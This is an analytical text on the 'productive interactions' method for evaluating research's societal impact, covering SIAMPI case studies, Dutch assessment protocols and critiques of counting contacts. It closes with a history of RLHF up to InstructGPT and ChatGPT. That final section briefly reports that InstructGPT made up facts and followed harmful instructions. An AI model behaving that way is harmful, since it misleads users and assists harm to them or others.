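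Absorptive capacity links the two explanations. The forensic company gained it by hiring the professor's graduates, and later sold training for users with its software. At the medical centre, the informatics researcher provided it by translating between the radiologist and the computer scientists. Nobody filled this role for the protocol. In each successful case, someone who understood the research worked on the user's side, or close to it, for a long time.

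Project funding makes such long support difficult. In SIAMPI's work on EU computing programmes, Barker and colleagues found that researchers hoped for impact but had to think about their next project, while local governments' priorities and the technology changed.

De Jong and colleagues also distinguished two ways in which researchers and users are connected. Basic research often reaches users through a chain, in which the stakeholder at one link is the researcher at the next. The brain-imaging tool, for example, passed from computer scientists to the informatics researcher and then to the radiologist, and the same platform could branch off into other uses. Applied research may resemble a "beehive", with researchers and many kinds of stakeholders working together, as in the Ambient Kitchen. In a chain, an assessor who interviews only a group's direct contacts may not reach anyone outside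 research.

### Interactions as a proxy for later impact

The team's main practical claim was that assessors can use interactions as a measurable proxy for impact that has not yet occurred. It argued that this solves the problem of time lags. The four projects give the claim little support.

Interactions can serve as a proxy for impact only if projects that go on to have impact interact differently from those that don't, and the difference is visible early. All four projects had plenty of interactions. The cancer researchers collaborated intensively with a body responsible for the protocols they studied, and by the end of the project they had a surprising result to show it. In 2001 the forensic software project had a link to a friend's small company but no finished product. An assessor who compared the two projects' contacts at those points could easily have preferred the cancer project.

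Counting interactions would have made matters worse. The Ambient Kitchen had the longest list, with a volunteer panel, demonstrations, online forums, newsletters and a website, but the team could not yet say what had come of them. The decisive contact in the brain-imaging project was a conversation between two hockey players, which no plan or annual report would have mentioned. INGENIO (2018), a conference abstract from the Spanish research institute of that name, makes the related criticism that the concept of productive interactions lost its potential when assessors turned it into a process of "counting interactions".

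Support after the research was the kind of interaction that distinguished the forensic software from the cancer protocol. It could be a better proxy than the number of contacts, but it appears late, so it shortens the wait for evidence by less than the team's claim implies. Still, in the forensic case it began years before the first sale, so it would have been useful to an assessor.

SIAMPI's wider results also show that using interactions as a simple proxy can overstate or understate societal impact. Barker and colleagues warned that setting up the circumstances for productive interaction does not guarantee impact. In computing, impact often took five to ten years and could depend on a regulator or a company far removed from the project. They also found cases elsewhere in which researchers had an impact without any reciprocal action from stakeholders.

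De Jong and colleagues declined to generalise from four examples and called their implications for research evaluation preliminary. That caution fits the evidence better than their statement about solving the time lag. A proper test needs many projects, as in the survey of 178 Dutch climate projects in de Jong's thesis, and should include ones that failed.

The team's proposals for assessors are more modest. One is to ask whether an institution gives its researchers incentives, and not only financial ones, to support stakeholders after a project ends. Asking this would have revealed a gap in the protocol researcher's case. But according to the team, the professor kept helping mainly because of his social network, so a department without such incentives could still produce another forensic tool.

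The team also defended the method against the criticism that it takes too much work. It said that two questions can guide data collection: with whom and how do researchers interact, during the research and afterwards, and what have they contributed to those people's opinions and activities? The same questions could help reviewers judge proposals. For the four projects, the team relied on about 16 interviews, nine in the Netherlands and seven on the Ambient Kitchen. That is manageable for a department that wants to understand a few of its projects, but a national assessment of every project would need thousands of interviews.

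## Health research and nanoscience

SIAMPI's two remaining fields differ in how directly researchers interact with the people who use their work. Health researchers in the Netherlands often deal with organised users, such as ministries, insurers and associations of doctors. Nanoscientists, who study materials and devices measured in billionths of a metre, mostly deal with other researchers, or with firms whose customers they never meet.

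### NIVEL and Leiden

NIVEL, the Netherlands Institute for Health Services Research, is an independent non-profit that studies what care people need, how providers organise it and how the government regulates and pays for it. It depends largely on outside project funding and mainly aims to influence policy and professional practice. Barker and colleagues interviewed all 15 of its programme coordinators and managers, examined 21 projects in detail and spoke to 20 stakeholders connected with them.

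Their other case was Leiden University Medical Centre, a hospital and research centre with about 6,500 employees. They chose three of its departments (Public Health and General Practice, Gynaecology, and Anatomy) and a related cardiology programme. They interviewed six stakeholders of the first department but none of the other two, because they did not receive the stakeholder information they had asked for. Researchers in Gynaecology and Anatomy also struggled to see how the interview questions related to the purpose of the study. The team suspected that the centre's earlier attempts to develop indicators of societal relevance had led these researchers to expect something else.

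Of the 26 stakeholders interviewed about health research, 20 were connected with an institute whose purpose is to be useful to stakeholders. The gap at Anatomy probably arose partly because its researchers had little contact with users. They worked on stem cells, expected clinical uses only in the long run, and hesitated to deal with patient groups and the public, partly because the subject was politically sensitive. The method produced the least evidence where researchers had the least contact with users, so it is hard to tell whether research without such contact also had less impact.

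### From setting the agenda to spreading the results

At both institutions, interactions with stakeholders continued throughout a project. They were mostly direct while people were setting the agenda and doing the research. Indirect interactions, through publications and reports, became more common once there were results to spread and apply.

NIVEL organised much of the early contact formally. It held consultation rounds with funders and other stakeholders and set up user groups for its projects. In Leiden, the public health department planned its research on care for the elderly with general practitioners, nursing homes and health authorities, who then cooperated in the projects. The department did this because ZonMw, the main Dutch funder of health research, required it. Health funders elsewhere have also become more interested in such collaboration, as Oortwijn, Reijmerink and Bussemaker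 (2024) noted in *How to strengthen societal impact of research and innovation?*

The shift makes sense because a nursing home can still change the research question before a study begins, while a finished report can reach people who never came to a meeting. But it also means that an assessor's findings depend on when the assessment takes place. An assessor who looks only at the last year of a project may see the reports and miss the conversations that determined what was in them.

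Barker and colleagues found that longer and more intense contact was associated with greater expected societal impact. This is limited evidence that contact increases impact, because they did not measure the impact that occurred. As in the computer science projects, the expectation of use may also have led to the contact.

### Why most impacts were small

Most impacts in health were small adjustments to existing policies, or confirmations of them. For example, reports on the future need for health workers largely confirmed the government's plans for the number of university places. Research that monitored how far chronically ill and disabled people took part in society also mostly supported current policy, and reimbursements for chronically ill people were adjusted.

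One would expect this from research that serves existing policies. A ministry that commissions a monitor every few years usually wants to know whether to continue a policy, and the answer is often yes, perhaps with a different budget. Larger changes need the agreement of many parties. A new medical guideline, for instance, involves several professional organisations, and general practitioners then have to follow it.

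The method handles confirmations poorly, because a ministry that reads a report and keeps its policy has not visibly changed its behaviour. The report may still have mattered if the ministry would otherwise have cut the number of places, but showing this would require knowing what would have happened without the report. Barker and colleagues still counted confirmations as impacts, which is fair to an institute like NIVEL but makes it hard to distinguish a report that supported a policy from an unnecessary one.

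They also found a more drastic case, in which politicians postponed a local health centre for the elderly after research indicated that such centres lead to a spurious rise in care. The change is easy to see, but parties with different interests were involved, and the research was probably not the only reason for it.

Some effects involved people nobody had considered stakeholders. Researchers studied the health effects of a large steel mill, and the obvious audience was local general practitioners and residents. The organisations that decide where to place environmental measuring stations later became involved too. An assessor who interviews only the people on a project's contact list would miss these organisations.

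### Contextual response analysis

The team tried a method called contextual response analysis on some of NIVEL's publications to look for such unknown users. Ad Prins and Jack Spaapen later described the method in the fteval Journal (2017) and applied it there to Dutch social science and humanities research.

The analyst picks out distinctive words from the title of each publication, enters them into several search engines, and keeps all the results, not just the top ones. The analyst then removes results that give little evidence about use in society, such as the institute's references to itself and listings by booksellers, publishers and libraries. Prins and Spaapen also left out scientific journals, because they counted academic citations separately.

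The analyst then identifies who runs each remaining website and sorts these users by sector, such as health, education or government, and by function, such as a professional association, a news site or a blog. This produces a profile of how many users each publication has in each sector. An institute can compare its mission with the profile to see whether the audiences it wants to reach appear there, and whether it has any audiences it did not know about.

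Sorting the users takes the most work. An analysis for PBL (2012), the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, used 108 search strings for 40 reports and found 6,646 references. Many websites mentioned the same report several times, so the analysis counted each website once per report, which left 3,741 unique references from 2,044 websites.

NIVEL's users included hospitals, general practices, local health authorities, insurers, advisory firms and newspapers, as well as academics. Between 30% and 50% of the references were in documents such as PDFs, which Barker and colleagues took as a sign that they were not superficial. This is only modest evidence, since a document can include a report in its reference list without using it.

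### What a web trace can prove

A trace shows that an identifiable person or organisation noticed a publication and referred to it. As Prins and Spaapen acknowledged in the fteval Journal, it does not reveal the nature of the response. One of their examples was a book by Trudy Dehue about the rise of the diagnosis of depression. It had 206 users outside scientific journals, the most of the 13 humanities publications they listed. The book won a national prize for science communication, but academic psychiatrists attacked it fiercely, and a count of users does not distinguish admirers from critics. (Prins disclosed that Dehue was his partner, though a panel of researchers had selected the book.)

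Some users also misunderstand the research they cite. *Evaluating the societal quality of research carried out by PBL* (De Wit and Merkx, 2014) gives an example. PBL had helped to write scenarios of possible futures for national policy makers, and local authorities used them as forecasts of how many houses and offices they would need. The scenarios changed what the authorities did, which counts as societal impact, but also gave them a false sense of certainty.

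A high count may also reflect a topic's prominence more than a report's influence. The PBL report with the most users (412 websites) compared options for a national network of nature areas. According to de Wit and Merkx, it appeared when the government had just cut the network's budget and people were already arguing about it. The report played an important part in that debate, but many of the 412 websites would presumably have discussed the network without it.

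A low count is even weaker evidence, because the method misses people without websites and anyone who uses a finding without naming its source. In the Dutch parliament, for example, members and ministers mentioned PBL in 102 meetings between 2008 and 2011, but PBL could link only 14 of the mentions to a particular report. The analysis also made no claims about use that resulted from direct contact with policy makers, which it described as a very effective way to bring results to their attention. Search engine indexing can also affect the count, and a later analysis for PBL (2017) recommended giving search engines more opportunity to index the agency's reports.

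Barker and colleagues called the method a proxy indicator of societal impact. The evidence supports a narrower use that they also suggested, which is to find stakeholders outside the researchers' network. An assessor could then interview some of them about what they did with the report. This corrects a weakness of SIAMPI's interviews, which mostly reached people the researchers already knew.

### Who sets the agenda

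Even frequent contact between researchers and stakeholders can serve mainly one stakeholder. Barker and colleagues found that funders, whether ministries or private organisations, could dominate the choice of research questions, particularly if they paid for a large share of an institute's projects. Stakeholders with less money or authority, such as patient organisations, had less influence on the agenda and therefore on the kinds of impact the research had.

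Suppose a ministry wants to reduce spending on home care, while patients want to know why they wait so long for it. If the ministry pays for the study, the researchers may meet its officials every month, send them drafts and see their findings become policy. An assessor would find all three kinds of interaction and probably conclude that the study had clear societal impact, but nobody would have studied the waiting times. Researchers can also depend on a stakeholder for something other than money, as outside evaluators do when they rely on an AI company for access to its models.

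Researchers can also dominate the agenda. ZonMw thought that university researchers had too much control over it when they drew up projects with other stakeholders, at the expense of people with little research experience. ZonMw is a funder, so it is not a neutral judge of who has too much influence, but its complaint suggests that requiring researchers to work with stakeholders does not ensure that the stakeholders have a real say.

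As remedies, the team proposed that institutes involve a variety of stakeholders from the start, while the agenda is still open, because their differing interests can balance one another. NIVEL's consultation rounds, which included organisations that did not fund it, are an example. The team also proposed that institutes be open about who funds them and have checks that prevent any party from controlling the work.

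These proposals are sensible, but Barker and colleagues did not test whether they shifted influence to weaker parties. A patient organisation can attend every meeting of a user group without changing anything. An assessor could check for influence by comparing the research questions before and after the consultation and asking whose objections led to changes. This would be more informative than an attendance list, but the institute would need to keep its early drafts.

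### From a demonstrator to a customer

The team included nanoscience partly because people had made large promises about its effects on society. The team expected researchers and stakeholders to come together around particular uses, but they rarely did. The French cases were an institute in Paris and two collaborating groups in Orsay and Mulhouse, which worked on single-molecule machines and on simulation. The Dutch cases included groups at Twente that worked on smaller semiconductors and an electrical engineering faculty in Eindhoven.

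One research group worked with a company on circuits that convert analogue signals, such as sound, into digital ones. In joint projects, they made demonstrators, working examples that show a design functions. The company then scaled up production and sold the circuits as components to other firms, which could build them into products that might eventually reach consumers.

The research group could describe its work with the company in detail, but it rarely dealt with the company's customers. An assessor who starts from the group can therefore trace the research's impact only one or two steps. Starting from the buyers would be no easier, because someone who buys a device containing such a component is unlikely to know which company made the component, let alone which university helped design it.

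More fundamental research could be traced even less far towards end users. The main audience of a group doing such research was other nanoscience groups, and more applied groups were only potential intermediaries between it and industry. TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, followed innovation chains further than any other Dutch case, because it worked with its paying partners and sometimes with their suppliers. But suppliers are further from the consumer than the partners are, so working with them did not necessarily connect TNO to end users.

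French interviewees also blamed their research culture, which they said discouraged scientists from seeking contact with society. This seemed to be less of an obstacle for the Dutch groups. But some of the French groups studied single molecules, while the Dutch ones worked on electronics that industry already made, so the difference may be due more to the research topics than to the country.

### Uptake by the next link

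Barker and colleagues concluded that it was difficult to connect interactions in nanoscience with societal impact if impact meant that end users had a product, but they could find examples if it meant uptake in industry. A diagram in their report therefore shows "first-round uptake", the transfer of knowledge from research groups to the companies and institutes that first take it up. For the converter circuits, the assessor would only have to show that the company adopted the design.

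This keeps the method usable because both sides of that exchange know each other and can say what happened. It also fits SIAMPI's definition of impact, since a company that starts making a new component because of research has changed its behaviour.

The drawback is that uptake is weak evidence of whether the research benefited anyone. A company may adopt a design and drop it a year later, or sell it to customers whom an older design would have served equally well. An early cancer test is a reasonable intermediate goal because doctors have reason to expect that earlier treatment will save lives. Uptake by a company would justify similar confidence only if someone knew how often such components end up in useful products, and the nanoscience cases don't include those figures.

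The substitute is even weaker if the next link is another research group. Barker and colleagues were willing to consider communication with more applied groups a form of impact in this field. But almost any competent scientist can point to colleagues who use her results, so this standard would hardly distinguish research that moves towards an application from research that stays within science.

Comparisons between fields also become unreliable. Patients may notice within a year when a health authority adopts NIVEL's advice, whereas a chip company's adoption of a design may be many steps from anyone's daily life, yet both would count as one instance of uptake. An assessor can reduce this problem by stating how far along the chain from research to daily life the evidence reaches, and by asking the company about its own customers. But each further link requires more interviews, and the original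 group's contribution becomes harder to separate from everyone else's.

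## Interactions as indicators in research evaluation

A national assessment covers too much research to study with the interviews that SIAMPI relied on, so it needs evidence that research groups can collect themselves and a committee can read quickly. A group usually knows whom it has met and what it has sent them, so it can easily report its interactions. But a list of contacts does not show whether anyone did anything differently afterwards.

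### ERiC's four steps

ERiC wrote its 2010 guide for people who organise research assessments and for groups that have to describe their own work. The guide's definition of societal relevance covers both what research has contributed to a sector such as health care or a problem such as climate change, and a "well-founded expectation" that it will contribute something later. ERiC treated contacts with stakeholders as evidence for that expectation, because it held that research with such contacts is more likely to have an impact sooner or later.

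A group first states its mission, including the sectors it wants to serve. It then describes which of its results could matter to society, how they reached stakeholders, what shows that stakeholders were interested, and what effects the results had. Next, it draws up a list of indicators. ERiC advised keeping the list short and choosing indicators partly to allow comparison between groups. Finally, a committee reads the self-evaluation, interviews the people involved and gives its opinion. The committee also considers whether the mission suits the field, so a group can't succeed simply by setting an easy target.

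ERiC called for stakeholders to take part in evaluations by giving interviews, meeting the committee or joining it. It warned that they must look beyond their own experience and benefit when judging research. For example, a company that got a cheap solution to its problem may praise a research group whose work is of no use to the rest of the industry.

The four questions separate contact from effect quite well, so the committee will notice if a group writes two pages about its meetings and one line about their effects. The indicators make that imbalance harder to see. ERiC's sample list for architecture has 13 entries. Six are about the spread of knowledge, five are about the interest of stakeholders, and only two are about impact and use. Those two are income from the use of results and visibility in public debate, and visibility shows attention more than use. A group that completed the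 whole list would therefore report mostly on its output and contacts, probably because it keeps records of those.

The architecture indicators came from a pilot study that de Jong, van Arensbergen and colleagues (2015) described in *Evaluation of research in context*, a reprint of a 2011 article. They studied one faculty of architecture and seven of law, and interviewed 38 researchers and 34 stakeholders. Citation counts would have missed most of the architects' work. Nine well-known architecture departments together had only 462 publications between 1987 and 2009 in the journals covered by Web of Science, a citation database. The architecture faculty in the study employed 26 part-time professors who also worked at architectural firms and carried questions and results between the firms and the faculty. The number of staff with practical experience is a sensible indicator for such a faculty,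 but would show little about a mathematics department.

### The Dutch protocols

Dutch universities and the institutes of the research council NWO and the Royal Academy assess their research every six years under a joint protocol, which dates from 2003. ERiC's guide supplemented the 2009–2015 version, in which relevance was one of four criteria, alongside quality, productivity, and vitality and feasibility.

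The current version is the *Strategy Evaluation Protocol 2021–2027* (2020), by VSNU (then the universities' association), KNAW (the Academy) and NWO. Leonie van Drooge, ERiC's former secretary and a co-author of the 2011 article that introduced productive interactions, was in the working group that supported its drafting. The protocol's three criteria are research quality, societal relevance and viability, which concerns the unit's plans and resources for the next six years. A research unit, such as a department or an institute, writes a self-evaluation of up to 20 pages, plus appendices and at least one case study. The self-evaluation is a narrative supported by indicators that the unit chooses. A committee of independent academics, with outside experts if the board wants them, visits the unit and writes a report, which the board must publish within six months of the visit.

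Under open science, the committee also considers how far the unit involves stakeholders in preparing and carrying out its plans, "if possible and relevant". This treats contact with stakeholders as part of how the unit works, without requiring the unit to show that each contact led to something.

The protocol handles the time lag more simply than SIAMPI did. A unit may report societal impact that became evident in the past six years, even if the research is much older. This lets the committee judge effects that have already occurred instead of predicting future ones, but those effects may reflect the work of former staff more than the unit's present work.

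Committees assess each unit in light of its own aims, which works only if the aims are specific. Leiden Madtrics' *Research evaluation in context 4*, a blog post on how the protocols work in practice, reports that units have often described broad goals such as being "excellent, interdisciplinary, or international", which almost any unit could claim to have met. Some units also thought the sample indicators were compulsory, although one table in the protocol for 2015 to 2021 states six times that they are examples. Units can therefore treat optional indicators as requirements even when nobody in authority wants them to.

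NWO sets no quantitative criteria for its institutes and wants qualitative assessments that the institutes can use to guide their work. At the end of 2023, committees assessed nine of the institutes and rated them all excellent. Identical ratings don't show which institute most needs to improve, so the committees' recommendations were probably more useful to the institutes than the ratings.

A successor for 2027 to 2033 was published in March 2026, according to the April 2026 Upstream blog post *Research evaluation in the Netherlands to embrace open research information*. NWO reports that the three organisations' boards had approved the text by the end of 2025 and that NWO's institutes will first use it in 2029. The assessment will still cover quality, societal relevance and future viability. For the institutes of NWO and the Academy, it will also explicitly consider their national role.

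### The League of European Research Universities

In March 2017 the League of European Research Universities, a group of 23 universities, endorsed the approach in a position paper, *Productive interactions*. Jack Spaapen, who had led SIAMPI, was one of its two main authors, so the paper shows how far the idea had spread but is not an independent judgement of it.

The League described societal impact as the result of productive interactions in a network of researchers and stakeholders, who should work together from a project's design to its end. It rejected the view that knowledge moves in a straight line from basic research to application. It asked governments and funders to expect less from predictions of what a grant will produce. It also argued that common goals should replace competition and comparison.

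However, the League also recommended that universities reward all kinds of impact and consider it in promotions. If a promotion committee compares candidates using contacts as evidence of impact, a lecturer who wants to become a professor has a reason to hold more meetings, whether or not the meetings lead to any impact. The League warned universities against perverse incentives but didn't explain in its recommendations how to reward impact without creating them.

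### Nudging in education

Erasmus University's 2021 assessment of its nudging project used the approach for learning, and nothing comparable was at stake. The project ran from 2018 to 2022 and brought together universities and vocational colleges. Teachers designed nudges with researchers and tested them in their own classes. The partners hoped this would help vocational students learn more independently.

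According to Burghardt, the assessors worked from February to June. They read the project's documents and websites, and coded their eight interviews for interactions and for changes in attitudes, knowledge, relationships, networks and skills. They then wrote an account of how the project was meant to achieve its impact and compiled a table of direct, indirect and financial interactions. They also made a stakeholder map that placed each participant on a "participation ladder", a scale from public administration that shows how much say people have.

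The assessors found a stronger network, more sharing of knowledge, and teachers who were more aware of their skills and role. A PhD student was crucial as a mediator between the researchers and the schools. These findings would help the partners decide, for example, who should take over that role when the student leaves. They don't show that students learned more independently, which the interviews were not designed to test.

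The table of interactions included some that had already contributed to the intended change and others that might do so later. That is reasonable for a project still under way, but it makes the number of entries meaningless as a measure of success. The method gave the team no way to separate productive from unproductive contact.

The lack of a set period matters because a workshop that looks unproductive in June may change a teacher's lessons in September. Burghardt recommended that assessors and participants agree on a period in advance and decide who will continue the work afterwards.

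Another limitation is that the method does not record blocked interactions. Suppose a teacher designs a nudge with the researchers but her college won't let her test it. The table would include the design session but not the college's refusal. Burghardt suggested adding potential and obstructed interactions to the analysis. An assessor would have to ask about them directly, because people rarely keep records of meetings that did not happen.

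### Forty contacts and three

Benneworth and colleagues discussed the objection to counting interactions in their paper *Rethinking the Role of Productive Interactions in Explaining SSH Research Societal Impacts* (SSH stands for social sciences and humanities). A hypothetical example shows the problem with counting.

Suppose two research groups study infections in hospitals. Over two years the first records 40 contacts: 20 talks to hospital staff, 12 reports sent to managers and eight meetings with officials. No hospital changes anything. The second group records three contacts. A nurse phones about an article, a researcher visits her ward, and the two rewrite the ward's procedure for inserting catheters, which the staff then follow. A count of contacts would rank the first group higher, even though by SIAMPI's definition it had no productive interactions, unless its own researchers changed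 something as a result.

The definition is therefore sound on this point, but people misapply it. An annual report has room to list a group's meetings, but usually not to describe what people did as a result years later.

Counting only the contacts that led to a change would correct the ranking in this example. But someone would have to follow up all 43 contacts, and the count would favour researchers who talk only to people already likely to agree with them. Ranking groups by the share of their contacts that led to a change would be worse, because the second group could keep its perfect record by avoiding new contacts.

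Benneworth and colleagues proposed looking at how the contacts change the wider networks around them. Researchers and users belong to systems that value different things. A historian's colleagues may value a new interpretation of an archive, while museum staff may want an exhibition that people will visit. An interaction has lasting value when both sides find it valuable and relations in both networks shift, so that using the new knowledge becomes normal practice. In the hospital example, an assessor would ask whether other wards adopted the procedure, whether the hospital now consults researchers when it revises its rules, and whether the visit changed what the researchers study.

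Asking whether interactions led to lasting change is better than counting meetings. But evaluators have to wait to see whether a change lasts, so the approach loses much of its advantage over waiting for impact itself. Lasting relations are also not always useful. For example, a ministry and a research institute can settle into a comfortable routine in which every report confirms existing policy.

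### A method for learning

Supporters of the approach can reply that they never meant it for ranking. In a footnote to their study of architecture and law, de Jong and colleagues wrote that they were concerned with evaluation for organisational learning and not with rankings, for which they thought it was no use anyway. ERiC likewise wrote that "Evaluation is not the same as measuring", because a committee had to decide what the figures meant.

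The 40 failed contacts in the hospital example are informative for a group that wants to learn, because the group can ask why 20 talks left every ward unchanged. Perhaps the people who came had no authority over procedures. A list of contacts is a good start for that conversation, and a long list does no harm as long as nobody is rewarded for its length.

The reply is a fair account of what the method's developers intended, but they also encouraged the other use. The article with the footnote called productive interactions a proxy for future impact, ERiC told groups to consider benchmarking when choosing indicators, and SIAMPI's final report recommended using interactions to help judge proposals for EU funding. A reader of those passages could reasonably conclude that a group with more interactions was doing better.

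Bornmann (2014), in *Measuring impact in research evaluations*, placed ERiC's interactions among proposals to measure and reward institutions' efforts to achieve impact. He also described how researchers adapt to measures. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. When assessors count publications, for example, some researchers split one project's results into several papers. Bornmann expected that if assessors counted reports written for politicians, researchers would similarly write more of them, and someone would have to find out whether the reports benefited the country.

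A measure can affect behaviour even without a formal reward. *From ‘productive interactions’ to ‘enabling conditions’* (De Jong, Balaban and Nedeva, 2022) summarises interviews with 16 anthropologists and philosophers at four British and Dutch universities. Many had changed their approach to impact, or were considering it, because of what they believed their university wanted. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a university can't rely on calling an assessment a learning exercise, because staff will form their own view of what it rewards.

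### A survey of climate projects

The four computer science projects were too few to test whether interactions predict impact. De Jong, Wardenaar and Horlings (2015), in *Exploring the promises of transdisciplinary research*, looked for a statistical link between the two in two Dutch programmes on adapting to climate change. The programmes had a combined budget of €180 million and ran from 2004 to 2014, with the second starting before the first ended. Some projects worked with local organisations on regional problems. Others developed the underlying science and served as a control group.

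In January 2013 the team sent a questionnaire to 1,382 researchers from 316 projects. The team received 440 full or partial replies, which together with the programmes' records gave at least some data on 178 projects. Researchers indicated which of 22 kinds of organisation had been informally involved in a project without belonging to its team. They also described stakeholders' role in four tasks, from formulating the questions to spreading the results, and how much stakeholders influenced the research. They ticked which of 13 kinds of output they had used to reach people outside science. The team took the share of project members who came from outside research from the programmes' records.

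The team measured societal impact by the researchers' own opinion. The researchers rated, from 1 to 10, how far their results had featured in public debates, brought knowledge of climate change into investment decisions, created political support for adaptation measures, and led to measures that were carried out. The team then averaged the four ratings.

| Feature of the project | Rank correlation with reported impact | Standardised coefficient in the regression |
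|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders' influence on the research | 0.50 | dropped |
| Prominence of stakeholders' role | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Kinds of organisation informally involved | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Kinds of output for people outside science | 0.31 | dropped |
| Share of project members from outside research | 0.12 (not significant) | −0.24 |

The regression estimates how each feature relates to impact when the others stay the same. The team removed features that added little. The final model covered 54 projects and explained about 27% of the variation in reported impact, or 22% after adjusting for the number of features.

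De Jong and colleagues concluded that societal benefit comes mainly from informal involvement and a variety of outputs, and much less from giving stakeholders a prominent role or influence. Their results support this for new and improved contacts, the second benefit they studied, but not for societal impact, where stakeholder prominence had the largest coefficient. The coefficient for prominence was even larger, at 0.61, for measures that someone carried out, which is the rating closest to SIAMPI's idea of changed behaviour.

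Formal arrangements were weaker predictors of impact. Projects designed around local partners did not report significantly more impact overall than academic ones, although the programme also required academic projects to involve stakeholders, which made the two groups more alike. A larger share of outside members was associated with less impact in the regression, but this finding is fragile because the simple correlation was slightly positive. The team advised funders to reconsider their emphasis on formal partners and to make room for informal contact. This advice fits the case of the Spanish researchers who had worked with the same people for decades without a contract.

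The thesis version's summary statistics also report impossible maximum scores of 75 for prominence, which is scored from 1 to 5, and 44.2 for influence, which is scored from 1 to 10. If these are not just printing errors, a few projects with such scores could have distorted the regression. The rank correlations are probably safer evidence because they are less sensitive to extreme values, and they show a moderate link between stakeholders' role and reported impact.

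Even a moderate link may be partly spurious, because the same researchers reported both the interactions and the impact, and someone proud of a project may rate both generously. The team left stakeholders out of the survey partly because organisations had changed their representatives over the years, and a random check found that a fair number of those listed were secretaries. The expectation that research would be used may also have led to the involvement, as in the computer science and health cases.

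The survey's main limitation for research evaluation is that it asked about interactions and impact at the same time, when many projects had already ended. It therefore could not show whether an assessor who saw the interactions early would have predicted the impact. It also measured the variety of organisations and outputs and the role of stakeholders, but not the number of contacts, so it doesn't support counting meetings as a way to evaluate research.

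### Pathways to impact

Muhonen, Benneworth and Olmos-Peñuela (2020), in *From productive interactions to impact pathways*, tried to describe how interactions lead to change. They compared 60 examples of societal impact from the social sciences and humanities by type of knowledge, research aim, interactions and who benefited. From these they derived twelve pathways and sorted them into four groups: dissemination, co-creation, response to societal change, and driving societal change.

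The same contact can mean different things on different pathways. In another invented example, a city official phones a historian of migration. On a dissemination pathway, the official has read the historian's book, and the call is a sign that the book reached someone who could use it. On a co-creation pathway, the two are already planning a study together and the call is routine. If refugees have just arrived in the city, the official may be phoning every expert she can find, and the call is better evidence of the city's need than of the historian's efforts. An assessor who knows the pathway can ask what should happen next and check whether it happened.

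The twelve pathways describe how impact came about in 60 cases. Because all the cases had impact, the pathways can't show how often the same sequence of contacts leads to none. Each pathway also rests on only five cases on average. For both reasons, a university can't reliably use them to choose among new projects. They are more useful for learning, because a group can compare its own project with a pathway and see which step is missing. Muhonen and colleagues also argued that research without societal impact isn't necessarily useless, and that assessors should pay attention to the conditions that support impact.

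Some of those conditions concern the users. Kalliomäki, Ruoppila and Airaksinen (2021), in *It takes two to tango*, called the original three types of interaction disappointingly superficial. They studied two Finnish programmes in which cities paid for academic research on urban problems. City officials who draft proposals for politicians can bring research into a decision or keep it out, depending on their skills and their attitude to academic work. The researcher's record of contacts would look the same either way. Assessors should therefore ask what the user was able to do with the research, which was also the difference between the forensic software and the cancer protocol.

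De Jong and colleagues counted more than 200 publications that had built on the three founding articles about productive interactions by 2022. They nevertheless judged that the concept has limited value for studying impact before it happens. This is more cautious than the earlier claim, which de Jong had helped to make, that interactions are a proxy for impact. They proposed that assessors check organisations for "enabling conditions", such as practical help from a university or money from a funder for work with stakeholders. Universities and funders would then share responsibility with individual researchers, who could fairly object to an assessment of their contacts if nobody had given them time to make any. But enabling conditions are one step further from impact than interactions are. A university can open an office for public engagement within a year, but an assessor would still need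 to find out whether the office led to contacts and whether anyone acted differently because of them.

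## Training AI models from human feedback

AI companies train chatbots partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which outputs people prefer. The company then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and by the end of 2022 OpenAI had used the technique to train ChatGPT. This alignment research clearly reached a product, but SIAMPI's categories fit the case badly because the researchers worked for the companies that used their results.

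### From video clips to ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Someone normally has to write a formula for the reward, which is hard for a task like scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) derived the reward from people's choices instead. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and asked which clip was better.

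The reward model gives each moment in a clip a score. If the scores in clip A add up to R_A and those in clip B to R_B, the model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers A is:

exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is 50% when the two clips' total scores are equal, and about 73% when A leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the robot practises to raise its predicted score, and people compare new clips of its behaviour. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that others had already learned rewards from human comparisons, but they made this work with deep neural networks and on much harder tasks.

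Paul Christiano, the first author, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), an essay about his work at OpenAI, that a prototype with language models in mid-2017 did not look promising, and that his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018 to try again. The team reported its results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Its models learned to continue a text in a chosen style from very little feedback. When trained to summarise articles, however, they became "smart copiers", which mostly copied whole sentences from the article.

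In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the technique to GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gave the answers, and called the resulting model InstructGPT.

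The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters. When the models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. These figures reflect the contractors' preferences, although contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. InstructGPT still made up facts, and it usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful.

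Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 and 2022 papers, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers who build on its models (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022). It called this the first use of its alignment research in its product. In its launch post for ChatGPT that November, OpenAI wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

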